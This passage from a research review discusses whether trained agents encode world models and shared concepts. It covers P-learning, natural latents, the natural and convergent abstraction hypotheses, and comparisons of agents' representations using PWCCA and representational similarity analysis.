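Most agents are never trained on goals that involve counting lever pulls. Letcher and colleagues use agents with more ordinary goals, such as reaching a location, and give the observer more information, including the agent's $Q$-values as well as its policy and rewards. Their method, P-learning, reverses Q-learning by searching for a transition function consistent with the agent's values.

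For each goal $g$, the value of an action is an average over the states it might lead to:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(s',g), \qquad M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g).$$

$M(s',g)$ is the value of arriving in state $s'$ under goal $g$. The observer knows everything in this equation except the transition function $P$. P-learning starts with a guess at $P$, computes the $Q$-values that the guess implies, and adjusts the guess to bring them closer to the agent's actual $Q$-values.

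Each goal gives one equation in the same unknown probabilities. Stacking the equations gives a matrix $M$ with a row for each goal and a column for each state. If $M$ has as many linearly independent rows as there are states, only one transition function fits the values. Trivial goals, whose reward is the same everywhere, don't help because together they add at most one independent row.

A small example shows what happens with too few goals. A robot presses a button and ends up permanently in one of three rooms, A, B or C. Under the first goal, the reward per step is 0 in room A, 0.5 in B and 1 in C. Under the second goal, it is 1 in B and 0 in the other rooms. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 10. The table compares three possible transition functions.

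| Chances of A, B and C | Value of the button, first goal | Value of the button, second goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

The observer can't distinguish them using the first goal alone. With the second goal, the observer can calculate that B has a chance of $4/10 = 0.4$. The remaining chances then follow from the first goal and the fact that all the chances add up to 1. Letcher and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that more policies or more discount factors cannot generally replace more goals. The robot can't leave the room it lands in, so its policy there makes no difference, and changing the discount factor multiplies the value of all three rooms by the same amount.

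When the values don't determine the model, P-learning still returns one. In a finite environment, the part that the values don't determine stays as it was in the initial guess. An observer who started with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would "recover" the correct model from the first goal alone, but would be wrong to credit the agent with that knowledge.

In a stochastic environment, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. Fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. $N-1$ goals with generic rewards are enough if the observer knows which $N$ states an action might lead to, and $2N-1$ are enough if the observer knows only that there are at most $N$ such states.

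### Models recovered from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares divided into four rooms. To check each recovered model, they used it to plan for goals the agent had never trained on, then measured how well the resulting policies did in the real environment.

| Version | Training goals | Result on new goals | What the observer supplied |
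|---|---|---|---|
| Every move succeeds | 1 | Optimal | Random variation in the rewards, and the fact that each move has one outcome |
| Wind turns half of all moves sideways | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal | The fact that each move ends on the same square or one of its four neighbours |
| Four squares teleport the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal | No list of likely destinations |

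The help in the last column matters when judging the small numbers of goals. The varied rewards removed the ties in value that made the earlier maze ambiguous. In the windy version, knowing the neighbours reduced the unknown probabilities for each move from 68 to 5. Four goals supply four equations, and the rule that probabilities add up to 1 supplies the fifth. The result for the teleporting version is more surprising, because the theorem guarantees success only with 68 goals. Fewer may have been enough because most moves in that version still have a single outcome, which leaves fewer alternatives that fit.

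In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints tries to bring its fingertip to a target. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on four targets. The agents' value estimates were fairly inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered models was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside these models were close to optimal at reaching a target twice as far out as any in training, reaching a particular pair of joint angles, and rotating at a particular speed, even though none of the training rewards had depended on speed.

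The agents' values probably contained information about speed because an agent can't predict its return accurately from position alone. How soon the fingertip reaches a target also depends on how fast the joints are already turning.

Agents that earned higher returns also had more accurate models. Across 42 network sizes, with ten training runs each, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its recovered model was −0.98. This fits the idea that competence requires an accurate model, although larger networks might improve return and model accuracy for separate reasons.

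The experiment most relevant to shared representations uses MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent was trained on four target positions and another on four target velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode how all the connected variables behave. Velocity affects where the car will be, and position on the slope affects how fast it will be going, so each agent needs to model both. By the same reasoning, neither agent needs to learn the car's colour, because it doesn't affect position or velocity.

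I would be cautious about the factor of 42, however, because both extractions start from a guess that the next state is nearly the same as the present one. The car moves at most 0.07 per step on a track 1.8 long, so this guess is already good. If the reported errors are scaled by the variance of the states, which is a common choice, a model in which the car never moved would have an error of about 0.006. The recovered models have errors of about 0.007, so some of their similarity could come from the extraction method. The planning tests are stronger evidence, because nobody could plan a route up the hill in a model where the car stands still, and policies trained inside the position-trained agent's model did well on new goals. Running the same extraction on an untrained agent would help show how much of the similarity comes from the method.

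### One model, or many fragments

These results show that an observer can assemble a model from an agent's behaviour or values across many goals, but not that the agent itself has assembled one.

A robot could have a separate small network for each bet about the lever and a switch that selects a network according to the goal. Each network stores a single learned choice, such as "more than two" or "at most three". An observer who tries every goal will find where the choices switch from "more than" to "at most" and conclude that the hatch opens about 30% of the time. The theorem guarantees that this conclusion is sound, but no part of the robot represents 30%, and damage to one network would leave all the other bets unchanged. Another robot could behave identically by estimating the probability once and using that estimate for every bet.

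The same is true of values. In the three-room example, one network could store the value 5 for the first goal and another could store the value 4 for the second. Someone would need both values to work out the chance of landing in room B.

Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of them. The argument holds for the agent's activations taken across all the goals in the proof. Under any one goal, though, the activations only have to produce the right action for that goal. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether those activations also contain the rest of the model.

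The theorem recovers the environment's real transition probabilities, and it can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly. Richens and colleagues also offer a version that recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a single model for all goals, so it can't be used to show that such a model exists.

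There is still a good practical reason to expect some sharing. The robot with separate networks would need 100,000 of them for an environment with only 20 states, and it would have to learn each bet from scratch. An agent that stored the transition probabilities once could use them for every bet. Letcher and colleagues cite a result by Hanlin Zhu, Baihe Huang and Stuart Russell that in some families of environments, a circuit for the transition function can be exponentially smaller than one for the optimal values. In such an environment, a network with limited capacity and many goals would benefit a lot from sharing. Experiments are needed to find out how much of that benefit ordinary training achieves.

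The proofs have even less bearing on ordering. Like the fetching agents described earlier, a goal-conditioned robot could change its colour weight with its goal. If it corrected for the weight before choosing an action, it would have the same policy as a robot with fixed weights. An observer would then recover the same transition function from both, and any theorem about policies or values would apply equally to both.

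The proofs also limit how much the models of separately trained agents can differ. If two agents in the same environment each have a model with an error of at most 0.05, their models differ by at most 0.10 on any transition. The agents don't need a common prior for this, because both models approximate the same environment. However, the comparison uses a list of states that the researchers chose, and both agents must be competent at goals stated in terms of that list. If neither agent receives a goal that distinguishes red keys from blue ones, and colour has no effect on anything else, the theorem gives no reason to expect either agent to represent the difference.

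## Arguments about whether different learners form the same concepts

The theorems about many goals compare agents using a list of states that researchers drew up. People start without such a list, yet they often form similar concepts. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of groups on different continents, with no common language, who all came to think of water as one substance that flows, freezes, boils and can be drunk. But people don't always agree on what counts as a single object. Greek astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and only later recognised both as Venus.

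John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis tries to explain the agreement. In a talk for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he describes an abstraction as a summary of whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant far away. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but an engineer at the other end of a pipe needs only a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature. If $X$ is the full state of the gas and $Y$ is any variable far away from it, a summary $f(X)$ is sufficient when

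$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

The hypothesis makes a claim about the world, that these summaries are usually small, and a claim about learners, that learners of many different designs find approximately the same summaries, including most human concepts. The first claim could be true even if the second were false, since a small summary might exist that most learners never find.

### Translating one agent's concepts into another's

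In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concept corresponds to something in another agent's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity it doesn't observe directly, and their latent variables may be completely different.

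A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies the mediation condition if it accounts for everything the two sets of observations have in common, so that they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

It satisfies the redundancy condition if an observer could work it out from either set alone. In practice this is only approximately true, so Wentworth and Lorell require

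$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty that remains, in bits.

A natural latent is a variable that can be estimated from either of two parts of a system and that accounts for all the information the parts share. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. You can estimate it from either chunk, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no further information about those in the other.

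If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Alice's latent can be recovered from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, so it consists of information that the two variables share. Bob's latent contains all of this shared information because it satisfies mediation. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

This guarantee requires Alice's latent to satisfy the redundancy condition, meaning that it can be recovered from each set of observations alone. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially, or he could use $X_2$, and Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases.

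Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. Suppose Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, unless the coin is close to fair, so seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Bob's latent is the bias, which satisfies mediation exactly. In general, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits here. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

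Bob can therefore translate Alice's concept into his own, but Alice can't do the reverse, because knowing that heads are in the majority doesn't tell her whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9. Her latent isn't natural, because it accounts for only 0.94 of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share.

Bob's latent is closer to natural, but no finite batch of flips determines the exact bias, so he has to round it. If he sorts biases into ten equal bands, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the band, and the band leaves about 1 bit of the common information unexplained. More bands would improve mediation but worsen redundancy. Even in a textbook case, then, a latent can be called "approximately natural" despite quite large errors.

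The theorem is also limited because some environments contain no useful natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees common content but not a common ordering. Both of its conditions concern only information, so any reversible re-encoding leaves them unchanged. The key-fetcher and the red-fetcher described earlier would therefore count as having the same latents, even though they weight colour and shape differently.

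The theorem also doesn't prove that learners will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect them to. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which should suit a learner that has to make predictions with limited bandwidth. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which should suit a learner that can't rely on any single input.

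Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) extends this approach to models with many overlapping concepts, each relevant to a different subset of the observations. According to *Elementary Condensation*, the theory's central claim is roughly that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it.

### What different agents would choose to remember

An agent may also keep information because it helps with decisions. *Natural Abstraction* (2023) studies an agent that observes a state $x$ but can send only one of a limited number of messages to the part of itself that acts. An encoder $\phi$ chooses the message, and a policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a$ on the basis of that message alone. An encoder's value to an agent with utility function $U$ is the highest expected utility it allows:

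$$U(\phi) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[U(x, a)\right].$$

The question is when agents with different utility functions would prefer the same encoder.

Part of the answer comes from an ordering of information sources that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One source ranks above another if you could reproduce the lower source's messages by relabelling, merging or adding noise to the higher one's, without looking at the state again. Whitmeyer (2024) explains that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' law and maximizes expected utility does better with the higher source, but less careful learners may not. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), Whitmeyer proves that within a broad class of updating rules, only Bayes' law ensures that extra information never hurts a decision and always helps in some.

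Blackwell's ordering is little help when an agent has few messages. In the earlier example of a red key, blue key, red apple and blue apple, an agent with only two messages can encode either colour or shape. Neither can be worked out from the other, so neither encoder ranks higher. The agent that fetches keys would choose shape, and the one that fetches red objects would choose colour. With four messages, both agents could encode colour and shape, so they would have no reason to choose differently.

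The same difficulty arises with any number of messages. If two encoders sort the states into the same number of groups in different ways, Blackwell's ordering can't rank them. Every way of sorting is also the best one for some agent, such as one rewarded for naming the correct group. Agents can therefore agree on a limited encoder only if something restricts their goals.

Agents that agree at one level of capacity may agree on something quite different at another. The 2023 post reports cases where the best encoders at two sizes are unrelated. Suppose an object is a key, an apple or a cup, and is either red or blue, with all six combinations equally likely. An agent makes one guess, which earns 1 point for the right colour or 1.2 for the right shape. The agent does best to encode colour if its encoder can output only two values, but shape, which is independent of colour, if it can output three.

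| Messages available | Average score if they encode colour | Average score if they encode shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

An agent with two messages should encode colour, because two messages can't distinguish three shapes. With three messages, it should encode shape and ignore colour. Encoding a mix of colour and shape does worse in both cases. A larger agent may therefore lack a concept that every smaller agent with the same goal has.

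The post also considers preferences that most utility functions share, and finds that very weak natural abstractions exist under weak conditions, a much more modest result than the original hypothesis.

### Similar worlds or similar learners

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that when learners have the same concepts, it is almost always because the learners are alike. He imagines a board of 36 black and white pixels, where an agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. System A earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B earns points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner four-by-four square.

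Systems A and B see the same board, and both have to use short programs. Harwood expects A to develop concepts of the top and bottom halves, and B to develop concepts of the rim and the middle. If A had unlimited memory, it might store a separate rule for each pixel and have no concept of either half.

A learner's concepts may also depend on its sensors, since an agent with a black-and-white camera has no reason to develop a concept of blue. Harwood worries that the hypothesis will hold only if learners have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. It would then be close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

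A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that only one of these similarities, a shared environment, is essential. Differences in sensors matter less as learners become more capable. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they developed useful concepts of both. Differences in goals and constraints shouldn't prevent convergence either, as long as the learners have general-purpose abilities. An agent could avoid natural abstractions by simulating every detail, which would take an enormous amount of computation, or by using a bad summary, which would lead to mistakes. On this view, any agent that reasons both efficiently and correctly has to use natural abstractions. Each environment has a discrete set of them, and narrower agents use different parts of the set.

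Harwood's game doesn't refute the formal version of the hypothesis. If the starting colours are independent, no part of the board carries information about any other, so the only natural latent is a constant and the game has no natural abstractions to find. But "top half" is still useful to A because of A's scoring rule, so the formal theory may not cover the concepts an agent relies on most.

Another commenter suggested putting both systems on one board. Each would then have a reason to learn the other's concepts, because it would need to predict the other. An observer can also have a reason to learn their concepts. If a third agent sees finished boards without being told whether A or B played, it can identify the player from either top corner, which A leaves black and B leaves white. The player also determines the rest of the board, so the player's identity is a natural latent for any two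 patches that each contain a top corner, even though the scoring rules were arbitrary.

Harwood would probably say that the bystander must first care about the players. He makes this point about honeybees, whose dances indicate where food is. Humans can learn what the dances mean, but it took years of study by people who wanted to know.

### Concepts that an agent could learn but hasn't

Even if the world contains a discrete set of natural abstractions, the set may be far too large for any one agent to learn. The gas is a misleading example because the same few variables matter for almost every purpose. A city has traffic, weather, prices and friendships, and each can be summarised at many scales. Two agents with limited memory could use only natural abstractions and still share few of them.

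Defenders answer that some goals encourage general intelligence. In a board game that reveals how to win only halfway through, a good player starts by gathering resources and information that would help under many possible rules. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need has a similar reason to track widely useful abstractions and to be able to learn others when they become relevant. The proofs about agents with many goals rely on a similar incentive.

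This reply makes it plausible that general agents could learn each other's concepts, but whether they share representations depends on what they have already learned. An agent that has never needed to distinguish taxis from other cars may be able to learn the distinction, but that doesn't mean a researcher would find it in the agent's current activity.

Learning another agent's concept may also be harder than learning about the world directly. The concept may build on several other unfamiliar concepts, and the learner may not know the goal that made them useful.

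An unusual goal doesn't always require different concepts. For example, an agent might care only about where one particular gas molecule will be at a much later time. Pressure doesn't help it predict this, but because the molecule's path is chaotic, nothing else about the gas helps either without extraordinarily precise measurements. An agent with precise enough sensors could do better, so in this case the useful abstractions depend more on the sensors than on the goal.

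### Does physics provide a unique summary?

Critics also question how well the gas example works. In Ludwig Boltzmann's definition, a gas's entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its large-scale state. Positions and velocities are continuous, so there are infinitely many arrangements unless someone divides the possibilities into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't determine how large the cells should be. Gibbs's fine-grained entropy needs no cells, but in an isolated system it never changes, so the familiar increase in entropy appears only in a coarser description. Observers with different instruments might choose different coarse descriptions and get different variables.

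Theories at different scales don't always fit together neatly. Ray optics is supposed to be the limit of wave optics at very short wavelengths. But ray optics predicts infinite brightness where rays focus, and explaining the fine patterns that actually appear there requires ideas from both theories. If physics is a patchwork of such theories, learners that operate at different scales may form concepts that don't translate well between them.

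The point about cells is weaker than it looks, because changing the cell size for a classical gas with a fixed number of molecules adds a constant to the entropy and doesn't change the temperature. Natural latents don't require cells, since they are defined by the information one chunk of gas provides about another.

But Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide their observations into two chunks, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that they make the same predictions about both. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that condensation likewise starts from agreement about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derives agreement about abstract concepts from that. If two learners have instruments that respond to different things, neither theory guarantees that their concepts will match. The objection from physics is strongest here, where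 it casts doubt on the claim that learners of every kind must end up with the same concepts, though it leaves the theorem intact.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, proposes a weaker explanation based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim quickly and efficiently, although their ancestors were very different. But the shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks. The post argues that learners likewise develop similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and that their concepts may diverge if either changes.

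One of these pressures is nearly universal, because computation always takes resources and good concepts save a lot of it. An atom-level description of an apple has around $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but a few variables, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. The post therefore predicts that even aliens would discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they lived at a similar scale to ours, they would probably also have concepts of liquids, containers and tools. They would need to study humans or learn from human data to acquire concepts such as chairs and promises.

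The post's main evidence that convergence can be fragile comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as humans do, but a change that humans barely notice can make it label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that humans could understand, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that it resembled a snowy mountain. Both kinds of classifier were trained on ordinary internet images, so the post attributes the more human-like concepts to the change in architecture.

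The post raises particular concern about moral concepts. A language model's concept of goodness might match ours in ordinary cases but diverge when strong optimization pushes it into unusual cases. If so, agreement in ordinary cases could make people too confident that the concepts match.

One commenter doubted that the two hypotheses are really different. If convergence only requires that learners be under pressure to predict accurately and to save time and memory, almost all learners qualify, and the convergent hypothesis makes nearly the same predictions as the natural one. Their predictions differ substantially only if convergence also requires learners to have similar goals, sensors, architectures or training.

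### Telling the two hypotheses apart

Both hypotheses predict that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar concepts, so researchers can't distinguish the hypotheses by finding this. The same problem affects much of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality.

Adversarial images show that agreement can be fragile, but they are not decisive either. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem limits the average uncertainty over observations about which Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Their latents could still disagree badly on observations that almost never occur, such as a carefully altered photograph of an apple. Two learners could therefore have the same natural latent and still disagree when someone searches for inputs that separate them. Anyone who plans to optimize heavily for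 a shared concept needs a stronger guarantee than the theorem provides.

A better test would keep the environment the same and vary the learners' goals, sensors, architectures and training methods. Researchers would calculate the environment's natural latents in advance, train each learner until it could handle a wide range of new goals, and then check which of the latents it had learned. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the learners should still have learned largely the same latents. If agreement fell steadily as equally capable learners became less alike, that would favour the convergent hypothesis. The researchers would need to decide beforehand how general a learner has to be to count. Otherwise a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could dismiss any learner that failed to converge as too narrow.

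## Agents trained on different tasks in the same environment

Several experiments keep the environment fixed and vary the task. Researchers train some agents to find fridges, say, and others to find lamps. They then show all the agents the same pictures of a kitchen and compare their internal activity.

The comparison needs a baseline, because agents trained on the same task differ too. A number called the seed generates the random numbers that determine a network's starting weights and much of its early experience. Two fridge-finders with different seeds end up with different activity, so the distance between a fridge-finder and a lamp-finder means little by itself. *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (Wijmans, Straub and colleagues, 2020) uses agents that differ only in seed as its baseline. With two tasks and five agents per task, for example, there are 25 different-task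 pairs and 20 same-task pairs. If the different-task pairs are farther apart on average, the task has affected the representation.

The seed baseline can also hide a small effect of the task if agents trained from different seeds already differ widely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that agreement between reinforcement-learning agents from different seeds can depend on which policies the runs reach, so some of the baseline distance may come from differences in behavior. The baseline also can't show whether agents are alike because of what they learned or because they have the same architecture. To separate these explanations, *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) compared trained agents with networks of the same design that had not learned the task.

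### Two measures and what they ignore

Wijmans and colleagues measured distance with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of units in one network and a weighted sum of units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over a set of inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If pair $i$ has correlation $\rho_i$, the PWCCA distance is

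$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},$$

where the weight $\alpha_i$ is larger for directions that account for more of the network's activity.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, can compare networks without matching up their units. The researcher measures how similar one network's activity is for every pair of states and puts the results in a matrix. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two patterns of activity, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The researcher can then compare the matrices of different networks, or check which kinds of states a single network represents as similar.

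Suppose two agents with two units each represent three squares of a maze as follows.

| Square | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| B | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| C | (−6, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Their similarity matrices, with rows and columns in the order A, B, C, are

$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.80 & -0.95 \\ 0.80 & 1 & -0.95 \\ -0.95 & -0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.80 & -0.32 \\ -0.80 & 1 & -0.32 \\ -0.32 & -0.32 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

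Agent 1 represents A and B as very similar, and agent 2 represents them as nearly opposite. But dividing agent 1's first number by 3 and multiplying its second by 3 gives agent 2's activity exactly. Every canonical correlation is therefore 1, and the PWCCA distance is 0.

Stretching therefore affects RSA but not PWCCA. Rotation doesn't affect RSA. If a third agent had agent 1's activity rotated by 45 degrees, none of its units would behave like agent 1's, but its matrix would still be $S_1$. Cosines also don't depend on the strength of the activity, so making the pattern for square A ten times stronger would leave the matrix unchanged. In the terms used earlier, PWCCA mostly tests for shared content and RSA for shared ordering.

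A low PWCCA distance can mislead in two ways. With three states and two units, a distance of 0 is almost guaranteed, because the states form a triangle in each network and a linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other. A reliable comparison needs far more inputs than units. The weighting also makes faint features count for little. If one network lacks a distinction that carries 5% of the weight and everything else matches, the distance is only 0.05, even if that distinction is between a fridge and a cupboard.

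### Agents that look for different objects

Wijmans and colleagues trained their agents in detailed 3D reconstructions of real apartments and offices. Each agent received a colour image from its own position and a code for the object it had to find. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It earned rewards for moving closer to the object and for stopping with a good view of it.

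They randomly split the objects in half, trained each agent with PPO on one half, and repeated this for three different splits. The agents had the same rooms, actions and learning algorithm, and differed only in which objects they had to find.

The researchers compared the agents' visual encoders, the parts of the networks that process the image. Encoders trained on different sets of objects differed no more than encoders trained on the same set with different seeds. The result held in four more environments and with a second encoder architecture. It also held for a different task, walking to a given point, when they trained agents on differently furnished versions of one apartment.

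A second experiment tested whether an encoder trained on one set of objects could help an agent learn to find the other set. The researchers froze the encoder's weights and trained a new policy on top of it. The new agents reached a good level of reward with less practice than agents that learned from scratch. Starting from the old policy instead of a new one helped even more, so the agents had also learned navigation skills that carried over.

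The encoder held about 80% of the network's adjustable weights. The researchers kept the rest of the network small because a larger policy could have learned the task on top of a frozen encoder with random weights. Random encoders can be quite informative, as Hermann and Lampinen found with untrained image classifiers, so successful transfer is impressive only if the policy can't compensate for a poor encoder.

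These experiments are good evidence that the encoders shared most of their content, but they don't rule out many other differences. Because PWCCA ignores stretching, encoders for different objects could have had quite different orderings without the researchers noticing. The code for the target entered the network only after the encoder, so an agent's encoder had to process a picture of a kitchen the same way whichever object the agent was looking for. Any dependence on the current goal would have appeared in later layers, which the researchers didn't compare.

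The tasks were also very similar, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge. An agent heading for a lamp still has to steer around the fridge. Both groups of agents moved through the same rooms and needed to recognise doorways, walls and free floor.

An earlier version of the work, *Insights on Visual Representations for Embodied Navigation Tasks* (Straub, Morcos and colleagues, 2019), found that the representations did differ when the tasks kept agents in separate parts of the environment. An agent that spends its whole training in the kitchen gets no practice at encoding bedrooms. So the task can affect a representation indirectly, by determining what the agent sees, even if the reward has little direct effect on how the agent encodes it. This also fits the result for the refurnished apartment, where agents saw the same furniture in different places. Wijmans and colleagues therefore recommend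 tasks that expose an agent to as much visual variety as possible.

### One maze and two learning algorithms

Halvagal and colleagues kept the goal fixed and changed the learning algorithm. Their maze, modelled on one that neuroscientists used with mice, has a single goal, and reaching it takes six two-way choices. They trained two networks on overhead images of the maze, one with DQN and the other with PPO. The networks were identical except for their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

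The researchers then recorded each network's activity in every state and computed the cosine similarity for every pair of states. They focused on pairs that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, meaning that both states play the same role in the maze once actions are relabelled, and pairs that have the same best action. In the DQN network, equivalent states became much more similar than average, but states with the same best action did not. The opposite happened in the PPO network.

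This would mean little if the two groups contained mostly the same pairs, so Halvagal and colleagues measured the overlap. Of all pairs, 2.4% are equivalent and 30% share a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent. The approximate counts per 1,000 pairs are as follows.

| | Same best action | Different best action |
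|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 15 | 9 |
| Not equivalent | 285 | 691 |

DQN's network is bound to show a little extra similarity between states with the same best action, because most equivalent pairs share a best action. Equivalent pairs can't explain the similarity that PPO's network shows between such states, because they make up only 15 of the 300 pairs that share a best action.

The results probably differ because the two algorithms train the network to output different things. DQN estimates values, and equivalent states have equal values. PPO mainly trains the network to choose actions. It also trains a value estimate on the same layers, but this estimate was less accurate than DQN's, and training the policy seems to have had the larger effect on those layers. Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze, grouping states by value produces the same groups as grouping them by homomorphism.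 The experiment therefore can't show whether DQN's network represents the symmetry of the maze or just the distance to the goal.

DQN and PPO also differ in their training data. DQN keeps learning from stored experience, while PPO uses only recent experience from its current policy. To separate the two explanations, the researchers added Deep SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from current experience like PPO. They ran all three on a smaller maze, four choices deep. SARSA's network grouped equivalent states together, as DQN's did, which suggests that the difference comes from the learning objective rather than the source of the data.

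The pattern was weaker in other games. In Cart Pole, both algorithms represented states with the same chosen action as similar, but only DQN also represented mirror-image states as similar. In Pong, DQN showed only slight extra similarity for mirror images, and PPO grouped states by action only near the output.

#### Does the grouping affect transfer?

If DQN learns the symmetry of a game, its network might be a better starting point for learning another symmetrical game. Halvagal and colleagues trained each agent on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer, and continued training it on another game. They used three seeds for each combination. The table gives the change in average score compared with agents that had no earlier training. Scores from different games aren't on the same scale.

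| First game, then second | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, Breakout | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Breakout, Pong | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Space Invaders, Pong | −5.9 | −4.2 |
| Breakout, Space Invaders | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Pong, Space Invaders | +0.9 | +1.1 |

DQN did better than PPO in four of the six combinations, but the evidence is weak. Only DQN's gain from Space Invaders to Breakout is larger than the standard deviations of the scores, and DQN's largest change was a loss. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that training on Space Invaders hurt performance on Pong because Space Invaders is symmetrical from left to right and Pong from top to bottom. However, Breakout is also symmetrical from left to right, and training on it didn't hurt DQN on Pong. The researchers call the link between symmetry and transfer a correlation and say that more seeds would be preferable.

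#### A language model that navigates from a description

Halvagal and colleagues also gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a small version of the maze as text. They described the same 15 junctions in six formats, including a tree drawn with text characters and a shuffled list of connections, and asked the model to find its way to the goal. States with the same best action had similar representations in every format. Equivalent states had more similar representations than other states at the same depth only when the description already showed some of the maze's structure. This effect was clearest for the drawn tree and weaker for an ordered list of connections.

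The environment, the goal and the network's weights were the same in these runs. A researcher could have concluded from the drawing alone that the model represents the maze's symmetry, or from the shuffled list alone that it doesn't. A study that compares two goals by changing a prompt therefore has to rule out wording and layout as the cause of the difference.

### Whether the two studies conflict

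Wijmans and colleagues found that the task made no measurable difference, while Halvagal and colleagues found large differences between agents with the same task. The findings are compatible because the two teams changed different things and looked in different places.

| | Wijmans and colleagues | Halvagal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The objects to find | The learning algorithm |
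| What stayed the same | PPO, rooms, actions | Maze, goal, network up to its output |
| Part examined | Visual encoder, before the target enters | Layers throughout the network |
| Measure | PWCCA, which ignores stretching | Cosine similarity, which doesn't |

The choice of measure alone could explain the contrast. Agents 1 and 2 in the three-square example are identical under PWCCA, but one groups A with B and the other doesn't. If Halvagal and colleagues had used PWCCA, they might have found DQN's and PPO's networks similar. Likewise, Wijmans and colleagues might have found that their encoders grouped objects differently if they had used cosine similarities.

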